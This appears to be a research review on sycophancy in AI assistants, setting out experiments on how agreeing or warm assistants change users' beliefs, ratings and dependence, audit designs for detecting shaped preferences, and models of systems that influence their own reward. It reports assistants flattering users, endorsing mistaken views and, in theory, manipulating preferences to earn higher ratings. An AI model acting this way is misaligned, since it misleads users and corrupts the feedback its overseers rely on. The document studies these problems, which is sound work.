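Another reward signal can offset the bias in user approval, as OpenAI believed its primary reward had done before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI targeted sycophancy directly when training GPT-5. It scored replies for sycophancy in conversations like those on ChatGPT and used the score as a reward signal. This resembles the agreement penalty, although OpenAI did not say how it set the strength. The large fall in GPT-5's measured sycophancy is encouraging, but GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways that may have contributed. If the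 same scorer also produced the evaluation results, they would miss any sycophancy it could not detect.

It may also be possible to reduce sycophancy without a detector or a list of correct answers. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) used the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method from survey research in which respondents answer a question and predict what others will say. Training treated a group of 64 replies from one model as the respondents. The resulting reward reduced sycophancy about as much as training on known correct answers did. The experiments used only one dataset, and the researchers could not fully explain why rewarding the predictions alone also helped.

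Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from explicit rules or AI judges could avoid inheriting human bias. But the rules can introduce their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded validating the user's views, and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong.

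They then trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with judges that followed these instructions, and compared it with versions whose judges favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the values emphasised and 36.9% with them suppressed. The difference had been 0.3 percentage points after ten steps and was still growing at 1,000. The researchers had chosen 20 values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values produced differences in both directions. A company that replaces its users' ratings with an AI judge therefore has to examine the judge's instructions as closely as it would the ratings.

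## Do assistants change the people who later rate them?

The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments had fixed tastes because the researchers wrote them into the instructions. Real users may change as they use an assistant. The feedback loop works as described only if an assistant changes what people believe, want or expect, and those people then rate later replies differently. Since 2025, researchers have tested the first step on several thousand people, but they have only partly measured the second.

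### One conversation about a conflict

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In the first two, participants imagined being the poster in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either defended the poster or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that either took their side or criticised them.

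Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how right they had been, how willing they were to apologise or make amends, how good the replies were, and how likely they were to use the assistant again for similar questions.

| Effect of agreeing replies, in points | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
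| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, which is closest to ordinary use. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. These participants rated it more highly, but agreement influenced both groups about equally, so scepticism about AI apparently did not protect people from its influence.

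These figures probably overstate the effect of agreement alone. An earlier version of the paper, posted by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) under the same title, gives the instructions for the live chat. One model was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was told to treat them as the opposite. There was no neutral model, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from agreement hardening people's views and how much from criticism softening them. The agreeing model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial assistants did, so the critical model was the unusual one. No one independently judged who was at fault in the live conflicts. Some participants may have been right, and a reply that told them so would have deserved a good rating.

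The conversation had just influenced the people who rated its quality. Someone who leaves a chat more convinced that they are right has a new reason to think the replies were good. If this happened, the chat shaped their ratings within minutes. But participants may have liked agreement from the first turn, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

Ratings can also fail to reflect harm. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to debug two programs. One chatbot endorsed the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. With the endorsing chatbot, students did worse on the task and relied too heavily on unhelpful advice in 47% of their interactions, compared with 3% with the other. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference. With only 24 people,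 the experiment could have missed a modest difference in ratings, but the ratings are unlikely to have reflected the difference in results.

### Four weeks with a warmer assistant

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people for long enough to see their ratings change. They had 2,028 British adults talk to an assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, which ranged from cold and formal to very warm. They made these versions by adding or subtracting a steering vector at different strengths. A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken a trait, in this case relationship-seeking, which included humour, simulated emotion,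 claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user.

After each conversation, participants rated the assistant from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Engagement ratings had fallen by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and risen by 0.19 for the cold ones, so about half of the change came from people finding the cold versions more engaging. Helpfulness ratings were almost the same for warm and cold versions throughout.

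This is direct evidence that exposure can change ratings. Participants were randomly assigned to a version and 89% of them finished, so the change is unlikely to come from a difference in who was rating. But people came to like warm replies somewhat less and plain replies more, which is the opposite of the example in which a user grows used to praise and comes to find plain replies cold.

The timing of a test would therefore affect its result. If people used an assistant once a day and the trend was steady, a seven-day A/B test would show an average lead of about 10 points for the warm versions, more than twice their lead after four weeks. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate how much people will like this behaviour in the long run.

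Attachment, by contrast, was higher with the warm versions. Separation distress, measured by how sad people felt when the week's conversations ended, was 6 points higher. It rose over the month in every group, most steeply with warmer versions. Much of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study. Interest in seeking AI companionship in future was also about 6 points higher with the warm versions. In a separate trial of 1,506 people who each had a single conversation, warmth had no detectable effect on this interest a month later.

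Kirk and colleagues also compared each person's "wanting", measured by separation distress, with their "liking". They classified 23% of participants as wanting the assistant more while liking it less. Random and unrelated movements in the two measures would put about a quarter of people in this group, so the comparison between versions is more informative than the overall share. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

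To check participants' self-reports, the researchers let them say goodbye to the assistant at the end, which took extra time. Although 44% of participants did so, the warm versions did not lead to more goodbyes overall than the cold ones. A month with a warm version also did not measurably improve emotional or social health.

Different feedback signals could therefore conflict for the same assistant. The warm version would lose its advantage in ratings but might keep or extend it in return visits. The claim about return visits is a prediction, because the study's schedule determined when people came back and the researchers could measure only their intention to return.

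Moderately warm versions scored highest on engagement and attachment, and people liked the warmest version less. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already about halfway from the default setting to that peak. A company that raised warmth slightly and tested the result for a week would probably see approval rise.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied agreement separately from warmth in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In the longest of their five experiments, they randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks on personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might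 be making a mistake, so that agreement could do harm. All three versions had the same instructions about tone, and none remembered earlier conversations.

Each week, participants rated on a seven-point scale how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assistant and from people close to them. They still favoured friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points (0.19 standard deviations) smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic assistant would lean further towards AI about 55% of the time.

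This shift appeared early and persisted, so the study does not show people moving further towards the assistant each week. The question was also about the assistant they had been using, so a smaller gap may mean that people judged it to be a good listener, without any change in what they wanted from assistants in general.

A second result is harder to explain as a judgement of the product. The sycophantic group was less satisfied with its real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although it spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues had preregistered this measure as exploratory. Their analysis suggests that satisfaction fell because the assistant came close to making people feel as understood as their friends and family did. If so, the assistant had raised the standard by which users judged other conversations, a change that could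 also affect ratings. But the researchers did not test whether users also became harder to please with other assistants.

Throughout the three weeks, people rated the sycophantic assistant as more helpful than the neutral one and felt more understood by it. Ratings of feeling understood rose over time, faster with the sycophantic assistant, while the other session ratings stayed level or fell slightly.

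In another of the experiments, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without labels, and chose one to continue with. Even after trying all three, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, when chance would have given it a third. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company that collected only the choices would not know the reasons for them, and might train its next model as if the sycophantic version had given better advice.

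In a further experiment with 1,099 people, the same researchers compared one sycophantic conversation about a conflict with one neutral conversation. The sycophantic version did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, so this is not a failed replication, but it does suggest that criticism from the other model accounted for a good part of the earlier gap.

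### Why one lead shrank and the other lasted

The warm assistant lost most of its lead in four weeks, whereas the sycophantic one was still ahead after three. This may be because jokes and professed feelings become less appealing once they are familiar, while people brought a new problem to each conversation with the sycophantic assistant, and it took their side each time.

The experiments also measured different qualities. Kirk and colleagues found the decline in ratings of how engaging and likeable the warm versions were, while the comparison on helpfulness stayed level. Helpfulness ratings also changed little over time in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. Helpfulness is the measure the studies share most closely, and its trends are similar in both, although only the sycophantic assistant started with a lead.

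The comparison groups also matter. A cold assistant may start at a disadvantage that fades as people get used to its manner. The neutral version of GPT-4o was as friendly in tone as the sycophantic one, so people had less to get used to. The shorter study also had fewer sessions. If the trend in Kirk and colleagues' data was steady, the warm versions would still have led by about 7 points after 12 conversations.

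Feeling understood rose in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, but Kirk and colleagues found that it fell in every group, and faster with warmer versions of the AI. Kirk and colleagues used a different model, and their measure also covered feeling connected and believing that the AI was aware of one's thoughts. Some of their participants discussed politics instead of personal problems. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which of them caused the disagreement.

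Kirk and colleagues' participants became more attached to the warm versions without finding them more helpful than the cold ones, so helpfulness ratings would have been a poor guide to this change. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants did rate the sycophantic assistant as more helpful, and a statistical analysis linked about half of the shift in advice-seeking to those ratings. A company that saw only the ratings would have concluded that it had a better product and would not have known that its users had become less satisfied with other people.

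### Ratings of half a million Claude conversations

In experiments, researchers tell participants when to talk and ask all of them for ratings. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude users, used ratings that people chose to give during real use, so it has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The researchers used an automatic classifier to look for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that might lead users to form false beliefs, hand over their value judgements, or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare in a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, where the most common severe type appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

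Among the more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. The pattern was similar across topics, so it can't be explained only by people rating some topics, such as relationship advice, more generously than others, such as code.

The researchers then looked at cases where the distortion appeared to have happened. Approval was again above average when the transcript contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had apparently acted against their own values or accepted a judgement that was not their own, and these users often expressed regret. Some who had sent messages drafted by Claude later wrote "it wasn't me" or said that they should have trusted their intuition.

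The low ratings result partly from how the comparison was made, because the classifier used regret as one sign of these cases. Even so, the contrast shows a limit on what a company can learn from ratings. People who have adopted a false belief don't know that anything has gone wrong, while those who send a bad message may find out the next day. But the study could detect their regret only if they returned to the same conversation and expressed it. A thumbs-up given before the message was sent would still count as approval.

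The higher approval doesn't prove that users preferred the distorting replies. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. People in distress may also be more grateful for any reply.

The researchers tested whether a reward model trained to favour helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness had the same tendency. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that were likely to draw out disempowering replies, such as a request for a verdict on the user's partner. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each prompt, and the researchers used the reward model for best-of-N selection. Choosing from more candidates did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies.

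Users' approval had therefore not given this reward model a strong preference for such replies, perhaps because other training data counteracted it. But the reward model did not penalise them either, so it would have done little to counter any other pressure in their favour. The test may also have missed a modest effect, because the model that graded the replies sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference, and the researchers had chosen the prompts for their difficulty.

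Flagged conversations increased between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10% of the rated sample. The researchers had to use rated conversations for this comparison because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones. Any change in who gives ratings could therefore have affected the trend.

A shift towards riskier subjects can explain only part of the rise, since the share of flagged conversations also grew within those subjects. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up over several months, whereas a new model's direct effect should appear almost at once. Users also showed signs of vulnerability more often. The researchers think it unlikely that people's lives had become so much harder in a year, so the remaining explanations are that users became more willing to confide in Claude or that the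 group of people giving ratings changed.

Only a greater willingness to confide would be consistent with the assistant having changed its users, and even that could have come from friends, news reports or other chatbots. The researchers would have needed to follow individuals over time to find out, but privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations.

### Evidence that the effects are small

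The changes in these experiments were mostly modest, and other research suggests that long exposure does not always produce large changes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

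Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Lack of ability probably doesn't explain the small effect, because Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found across nearly 19,000 conversations that AI changed minds more effectively than champion debaters and professional canvassers. But a chatbot can't make users read an argument about a subject they haven't raised, and Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk.

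This result weakens the assumption that a slight influence, repeated for weeks, must grow into a large one. It is weaker evidence about whether assistants shape users' ratings. The chatbot opposed people's views, which they may resist more than a sycophantic assistant's agreement. The policy also came up only occasionally, whereas praise can appear in every reply. Finally, an opinion about economic policy differs from a preference for certain kinds of answers.

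Other political experiments suggest that an assistant's ordinary answers influence people less than deliberate persuasion does. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models told to argue for one side shifted people's views, but ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect. The margin of error was narrow enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had considered important.

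Whether agreement strengthens political opinions is less clear. According to *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations designed to weaken people's views reduced their confidence for up to 21 days, but conversations designed to strengthen them had no such effect. People who already hold firm views may have little room to become firmer. But Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Rathje and others in which a single conversation with sycophantic AI made political views more extreme.

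An assistant's influence also fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If a person stopped using an assistant, much of its influence on them might therefore fade within weeks. A daily user would have another conversation before the effect of the last one had worn off, and the total effect would depend on how quickly the effect of each conversation faded.

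In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly that the persuasive power found in experiments has not appeared in the real world. This fairly challenges predictions of dramatic political effects. It is weaker evidence against the idea that assistants shape users' ratings, because a change in how users judge replies would be detectable only in a company's feedback data.

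Some users may correct for an assistant's influence themselves. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study grew tired of warmth, and some ChatGPT users in Noshin and colleagues' study had stopped trusting the assistant's praise. Longer exposure could make flattery less rewarding for these people, and their ratings could then push the next model towards frankness.

This only works if users notice the problem. Most of the students in Bo and colleagues' experiment did not, and Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the agreeing model as "objective" or "fair". Habituation might also lead engineers who train on users' ratings to add more warmth, if the usual amount stops pleasing people. Kirk and colleagues' participants disliked very high levels of warmth, which is evidence against this at those levels, but the researchers did not increase the warmth anyone received over time.

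### The missing link

No public study has followed the same users from exposure to an assistant, through a change in their ratings, to a model retrained on those ratings. Researchers have studied the stages separately, with different people and different models.

Kirk and colleagues come closest to covering the first two stages, because they randomised exposure and recorded ratings for four weeks. But participants rated only the version they were using, so a lower score in week four could mean that they had developed a new standard for all assistants or that they were bored with this one. Only a new standard would affect how they rated a different model. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants also rated only the assistant they had been given. Neither study ended by having all participants rate the same set of replies, a test that would have shown whether a month of warmth or agreement had changed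 their taste.

Studies of the later stages have the reverse problem. OpenAI and Meta trained models on real users' reactions but did not publish results broken down by the raters' earlier exposure to assistants. Williams and colleagues repeated the whole cycle, but with simulated users. The Claude study had real ratings and a reward model, but it did not link them to individual users' histories, and it did not retrain a model on the flagged conversations.

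Training can amplify a small preference into a much larger change in behaviour. If long-term users chose the agreeing reply a few percentage points more often, the next model might become noticeably more sycophantic. No published experiment has measured this shift, so it could also be close to zero, or negative if habituation is the stronger effect.

Outside researchers would find it hard to run the complete study. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of research on how people's interactions with AI change over time, notes that chatbot companies own much of the relevant data. Researchers can use conversations that people have shared publicly or donated, but these logs were not designed to reveal cause and effect. A company has the users, their ratings and the means to retrain a model. It could begin by comparing how new and long-term users rate the same replies, though the two groups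 would differ in other ways besides their exposure to the assistant.

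## How can shaped preferences be told apart from other changes in the ratings?

Suppose a company finds that users' approval of validating replies has risen from 70% to 76% in six months. The assistant may have influenced what people like, but three other causes could produce the same rise. Different people may be giving the ratings. The replies may differ, because the company has updated the model or users now ask about other things. And people's judgements vary from day to day even when nothing has influenced them. The same problem arose in the study of rated Claude conversations.

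### A worked example

Imagine that newcomers approve of validating replies 64% of the time and frequent users 84% of the time. At the start, frequent users give 30% of the ratings. Six months later they give 50%. If neither group's approval rate changes, the pooled figures are

$$0.70 \times 64\% + 0.30 \times 84\% = 70\%, \qquad 0.50 \times 64\% + 0.50 \times 84\% = 74\%.$$

The new mix of raters therefore accounts for 4 of the 6 points. The other 2 could be due to chance. With 1,000 independent ratings in each period, the standard error of the change is about 2 points, and with 10,000 it is about 0.6. If the remaining rise is too large to be chance, the auditor still has to check whether the replies changed, because a newer version may write better validating replies, or users may have moved from asking about spreadsheets to asking about break-ups.

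The 4 points may also reflect shaped preferences, because newcomers become frequent users by using the assistant. If that use made them fonder of validation, shaping explains both the 20-point gap between the groups and the 4 points. If people who already liked validation stayed while others left, the gap comes from selection and nobody's preferences changed. Both explanations produce the same figures. Reweighting the ratings to a fixed mix of users, as pollsters do, would remove the 4 points in either case and could hide the effect the auditor was looking for.

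Random assignment can separate shaped preferences from other changes in the ratings. The company could randomly assign new users to a validating assistant or a neutral one for three months, then ask everyone to rate the same saved replies without knowing which model wrote them. Using the same replies holds the model and the prompts constant. If the validating group approves 78% of the time and the neutral group 72%, exposure to the validating assistant raised approval by 6 points.

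The auditor also has to get ratings from people who stopped using the assistant. If users who dislike praise left, the validating group's approval would rise even if nobody's preferences had changed.

If each person rates one reply, the test needs about 800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference, and about 7,700 in each group for a 2-point difference. A large company could easily find that many users, but the trials of warm and sycophantic assistants had only a few hundred people in each group.

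Saved replies make the test less realistic, since users may care much more about validation when the business plan is their own. So the test could underestimate the effect on everyday ratings.

### How much judgements vary without any influence

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people change their answers when no assistant is influencing them. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The analysis covered 404 people who each completed three to five sessions of 60 choices over up to two weeks. Six choices appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their details so that people would not recognise the repeats.

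On average, people changed their answer to the same choice about 6–20% of the time. They were least consistent on difficult choices, where each patient had several advantages.

Not all of this variation was random error. The researchers fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, and the models were slightly less consistent with each other when the sessions were further apart. Some people came to rely more on the one or two features they considered most important, while others kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. The researchers could not tell from the choices alone whether someone who used fewer features was tired or had worked out what mattered to them.

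Judgements of chat replies may be even less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of replies and repeated the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 74% when the original preference was strong and 59% when it was slight. With so few people these figures are rough, but they suggest that reversing a slight preference is very little evidence that a user was influenced.

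Random slips largely cancel out in a big pool, so they cannot cause a steady rise in approval. They also make real effects look smaller. If one rating in ten were a random slip, the 6-point effect in the worked example would appear as 4.8 points.

Slips can also create a false trend if the auditor selects users by their first rating. Suppose 70% of users truly like a reply and everyone slips 10% of the time. Of the users whose first rating was a thumbs-up, only about 86% would give a thumbs-up again, even though nobody's taste had changed. An auditor who followed only those users would wrongly conclude that some had stopped liking the reply.

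### When everyone's standards rise

People's standards can also change together for reasons that have little to do with one company's model. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They used only votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of votes that both answers were bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, against an average of 17%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both years for a direct comparison, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

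The rise was nearly as large after the researchers controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, so harder questions did not explain it. A change in who was voting could not fully explain it either, because the same voters, identified by network address, became harsher by 1.9 points a month. Newcomers' first recorded votes were also harsher, by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived.

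Choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Chen and colleagues explain the difference by saying that voters reject both answers when the better one falls below the quality they now expect, but don't need such a standard to choose between two answers they can see.

If users' standards generally rise over time, a thumbs-up from 2023 may mean something different from one given in 2024. Side-by-side choices are less sensitive to such a rise, but they would still reflect a growing taste for validation.

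Better models kept appearing during this period, which is a plausible reason for the higher standards. The researchers could not confirm this, because the average strength of the site's models rose almost exactly in step with the date and they had no record of which other assistants the voters used. An auditor who followed the same users for a year would have the same difficulty. This method would rule out a change in who is rating, but rival products could still have changed what those users expect.

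Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift without knowing its cause. For each of 18 models, they estimated the monthly shift from pairs that did not include that model and subtracted it from the model's own results. With this correction, the average rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. This is a good way to compare models tested at different times. But it would also subtract any influence that an assistant had on all users equally, so it cannot show whether users have been shaped.

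### Four audit designs

A company that cannot run the full experiment has several partial substitutes. In each of them, people should rate the same saved replies.

| Design | What the auditor compares | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out users | Users randomly kept on a neutral or older version, and everyone else | People drop out of both groups for similar reasons | Running a second model for months |
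| First-exposure cohorts | Users who started in different months, all rating on the same date | Early users who stayed resemble people who have just joined | Little money, but weak evidence |
| Staggered launches | Users who received a version early and users who received it late, in random order | Outside events affect both groups equally | A slower launch |
| Delayed re-rating | The same person's ratings of a reply, weeks apart | People do not remember and repeat their first answer | Users' time, and a comparison group |

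Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe a careful form of the held-out design. Google used it to test whether the ads people saw changed how willing they were to click on later ones. For months, one group saw a changed selection of ads while a control group saw the usual selection. Google then showed both groups the same ads, so any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what the groups had seen before.

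That comparison gives no result until the end, so the team added a second one. Every day they drew a new random sample of people who normally saw the usual ads and showed them the changed ads for that day only. This sample and the long-term group saw the same ads that day but had different histories, so the researchers could watch the effect develop. Across ten changes to the ads, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. Partly because of such studies, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

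For chat, the method would need to use ratings of saved replies instead of live ones, to isolate changes in how people judge answers. Long-term users of an assistant may write different prompts and so get different replies from the same model. Comparing live ratings would therefore mix changes in what people ask with changes in how they judge the answers.

Experiments also become less reliable the longer they run. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* warns of survivorship bias and of unstable browser cookies, which can make a returning user look new. In a chat trial, people in the neutral group might also use a validating assistant from another company, which would make the measured effect too small.

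Staggered launches avoid some of these problems because they can be shorter, but most real launches are too quick to be useful. OpenAI's April 2025 update, for example, reached everyone in two days. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) proposes a statistical method for dividing the results of an ordinary A/B test into an effect of the date, an immediate effect of the new version and a further effect that develops as users learn. But if the difference between versions is still growing or shrinking when the test ends, the test cannot show where it will settle.

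Hohnhold and colleagues doubt that modelling can reliably separate these effects. They found that a small seasonal change in the immediate effect could be larger than the long-term effect they wanted to measure, and they got reliable results only after changing the experiment. Their advice probably applies to chat assistants too, since companies update them often and any slow change in taste is likely to be small.

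Comparing cohorts is the cheapest option because the company can use people who have already joined. But Chen and colleagues found that newcomers' standards also changed over time, so new users cannot stand in for people never influenced by AI. An auditor also cannot vary the date, the month of joining and the length of use separately, because any two of them determine the third. Cohort comparisons are best used to decide whether a randomised test is worth running.

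Delayed re-rating needs a randomly chosen comparison group with less exposure. If 30% of long-term users reverse their earlier choice, that may just be ordinary instability. The reversals are evidence of shaping if more of them go towards validation than away from it, and the gap is larger than in the comparison group.

### When a model changes the data it learns from

Researchers call a prediction performative when using it changes the outcome. For example, a navigation app that sends every driver down the road it predicts will be fastest may cause a traffic jam there. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory. The theory also applies to an assistant that influences its own ratings.

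Write $D(\pi)$ for the distribution of data that a company collects after releasing assistant $\pi$, and $\mathrm{Risk}(\pi, D)$ for the assistant's average error on data from $D$. There are two natural goals:

$$\pi_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\pi}\ \mathrm{Risk}\big(\pi, D(\pi_{\text{stable}})\big), \qquad \pi_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\pi}\ \mathrm{Risk}\big(\pi, D(\pi)\big).$$

A stable assistant is the best fit to the data that its own release produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. An optimal assistant has the lowest error of all possible assistants when the company judges each one on the data that its own release would produce. An assistant can have either property without the other.

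In an invented example, people who have never used the assistant want 20 of every 100 replies to validate them. If the assistant validates them in $v$ replies per 100, the average user comes to want $20 + 0.6v$. Engineers measure what users want and train the next version to match. Starting from 20, successive versions validate users in 32, 39 and then about 44 replies per 100, and the number eventually settles at 50. At that point the average user wants 50 and gets 50, so engineers see no reason in the ratings to change anything, even though people who have never used the assistant still want only 20.

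Now suppose that validation also makes users' wishes more varied, with a standard deviation of $0.5v$. The average squared gap between what users want and what they get is

$$(0.4v - 20)^2 + (0.5v)^2.$$

This is 625 at the stable point and falls to its minimum of about 244 when $v$ is 19.5. But an assistant would not stay at that optimum, because its average user would want about 32 validating replies and the engineers would take this as a reason to add more.

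Engineers can check that an assistant is stable by retraining it once on current ratings. To find the optimal assistant, they would have to know how users would respond to assistants the company has never released. Even then, "optimal" would mean only that the assistant closely matches what people want after using it, which it could achieve by making everyone want the same thing.

Repeated retraining settles only if the feedback loop is weak enough. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard condition, $\varepsilon L < \gamma$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the data move when the model changes, $L$ measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. In the example, each change is 0.6 times the previous one. If that factor were above 1, the changes would grow until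 every reply was validating.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that two rounds of retraining are enough to measure the feedback in models like this one. In the example, validation rises by 12 replies in the first round and 7.2 in the second, which gives $7.2 / 12 = 0.6$. The auditor can then calculate what people would want without exposure: $32 - 0.6 \times 20 = 20$. In principle, this method would not need an unexposed group.

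The method fails if something else changes users' tastes at the same time. For example, if a fashion for supportive language raises the unexposed preference from 20 to 25 between the rounds, the second rise is 12.2 instead of 7.2. The auditor would then estimate the feedback at 1.02 and expect the preference to grow without limit. The drift on Chatbot Arena suggests that such changes are common enough to matter.

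Chance errors also carry over between rounds. If a small sample leads engineers to add too much validation, the next sample comes from users influenced by that mistake. Gao and colleagues found that confidence intervals for the stable point could be much too narrow when based only on the latest round.

Hardt is fairly optimistic about retraining. If some part of what people want does not depend on the model, a suitable penalty can keep retraining under control even when feedback is strong, and the result still points in the direction of that independent part. But the penalty in the proof pulls predictions towards zero. A penalty for moving away from the last release, which is closer to how companies train chat models, would slow the climb in the example, but the climb would still end at 50.

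The direction can also change if feedback is stronger for some qualities than for others. If users learn to want more validation but want accuracy only as much as before, repeated retraining will make validation a larger part of what the assistant is trained to provide.

### When the reward itself can be influenced

In performative prediction, the changed ratings are simply new data to fit. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask whether a system should be trying to satisfy the changed preferences at all. They extend the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of a system that takes actions over time to earn reward. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process is

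$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle,$$

where $S$ is the set of situations, $A$ the set of actions and $\Theta$ the set of states of mind that a person can be in. A state of mind $\theta$ includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each one has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of the next situation and the next state of mind, so an action can change the standard by which the person will judge later actions.

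In one of their examples, a recommendation system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's original self rates the first conspiracy video at −100, but his converted self rates each later one at +100. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, converting him produces a higher total than leaving him as he was from the third video onward. No policy is best by the standards of both selves, because the original Bob would never want to see such videos and the converted Bob would always want to.

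Carroll and colleagues measure influence against an inaction policy, which represents how the person would have changed without the system. Held-out users are a rough practical version of this baseline. The researchers compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Why it fails or is too cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It pays to make people easier to please |
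| Final reward | The person at the end | It permits any means of winning that person over |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in old preferences and make the later person miserable |
| Natural-shift reward | The person as they would have become without the system | It gives up on helping people develop further, and harmful influence can still pay |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the system does not alter how they change | It often permits little except inaction |
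| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system becomes less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still push people away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Inaction may be the only acceptable policy |

Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary training on human feedback to final reward, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

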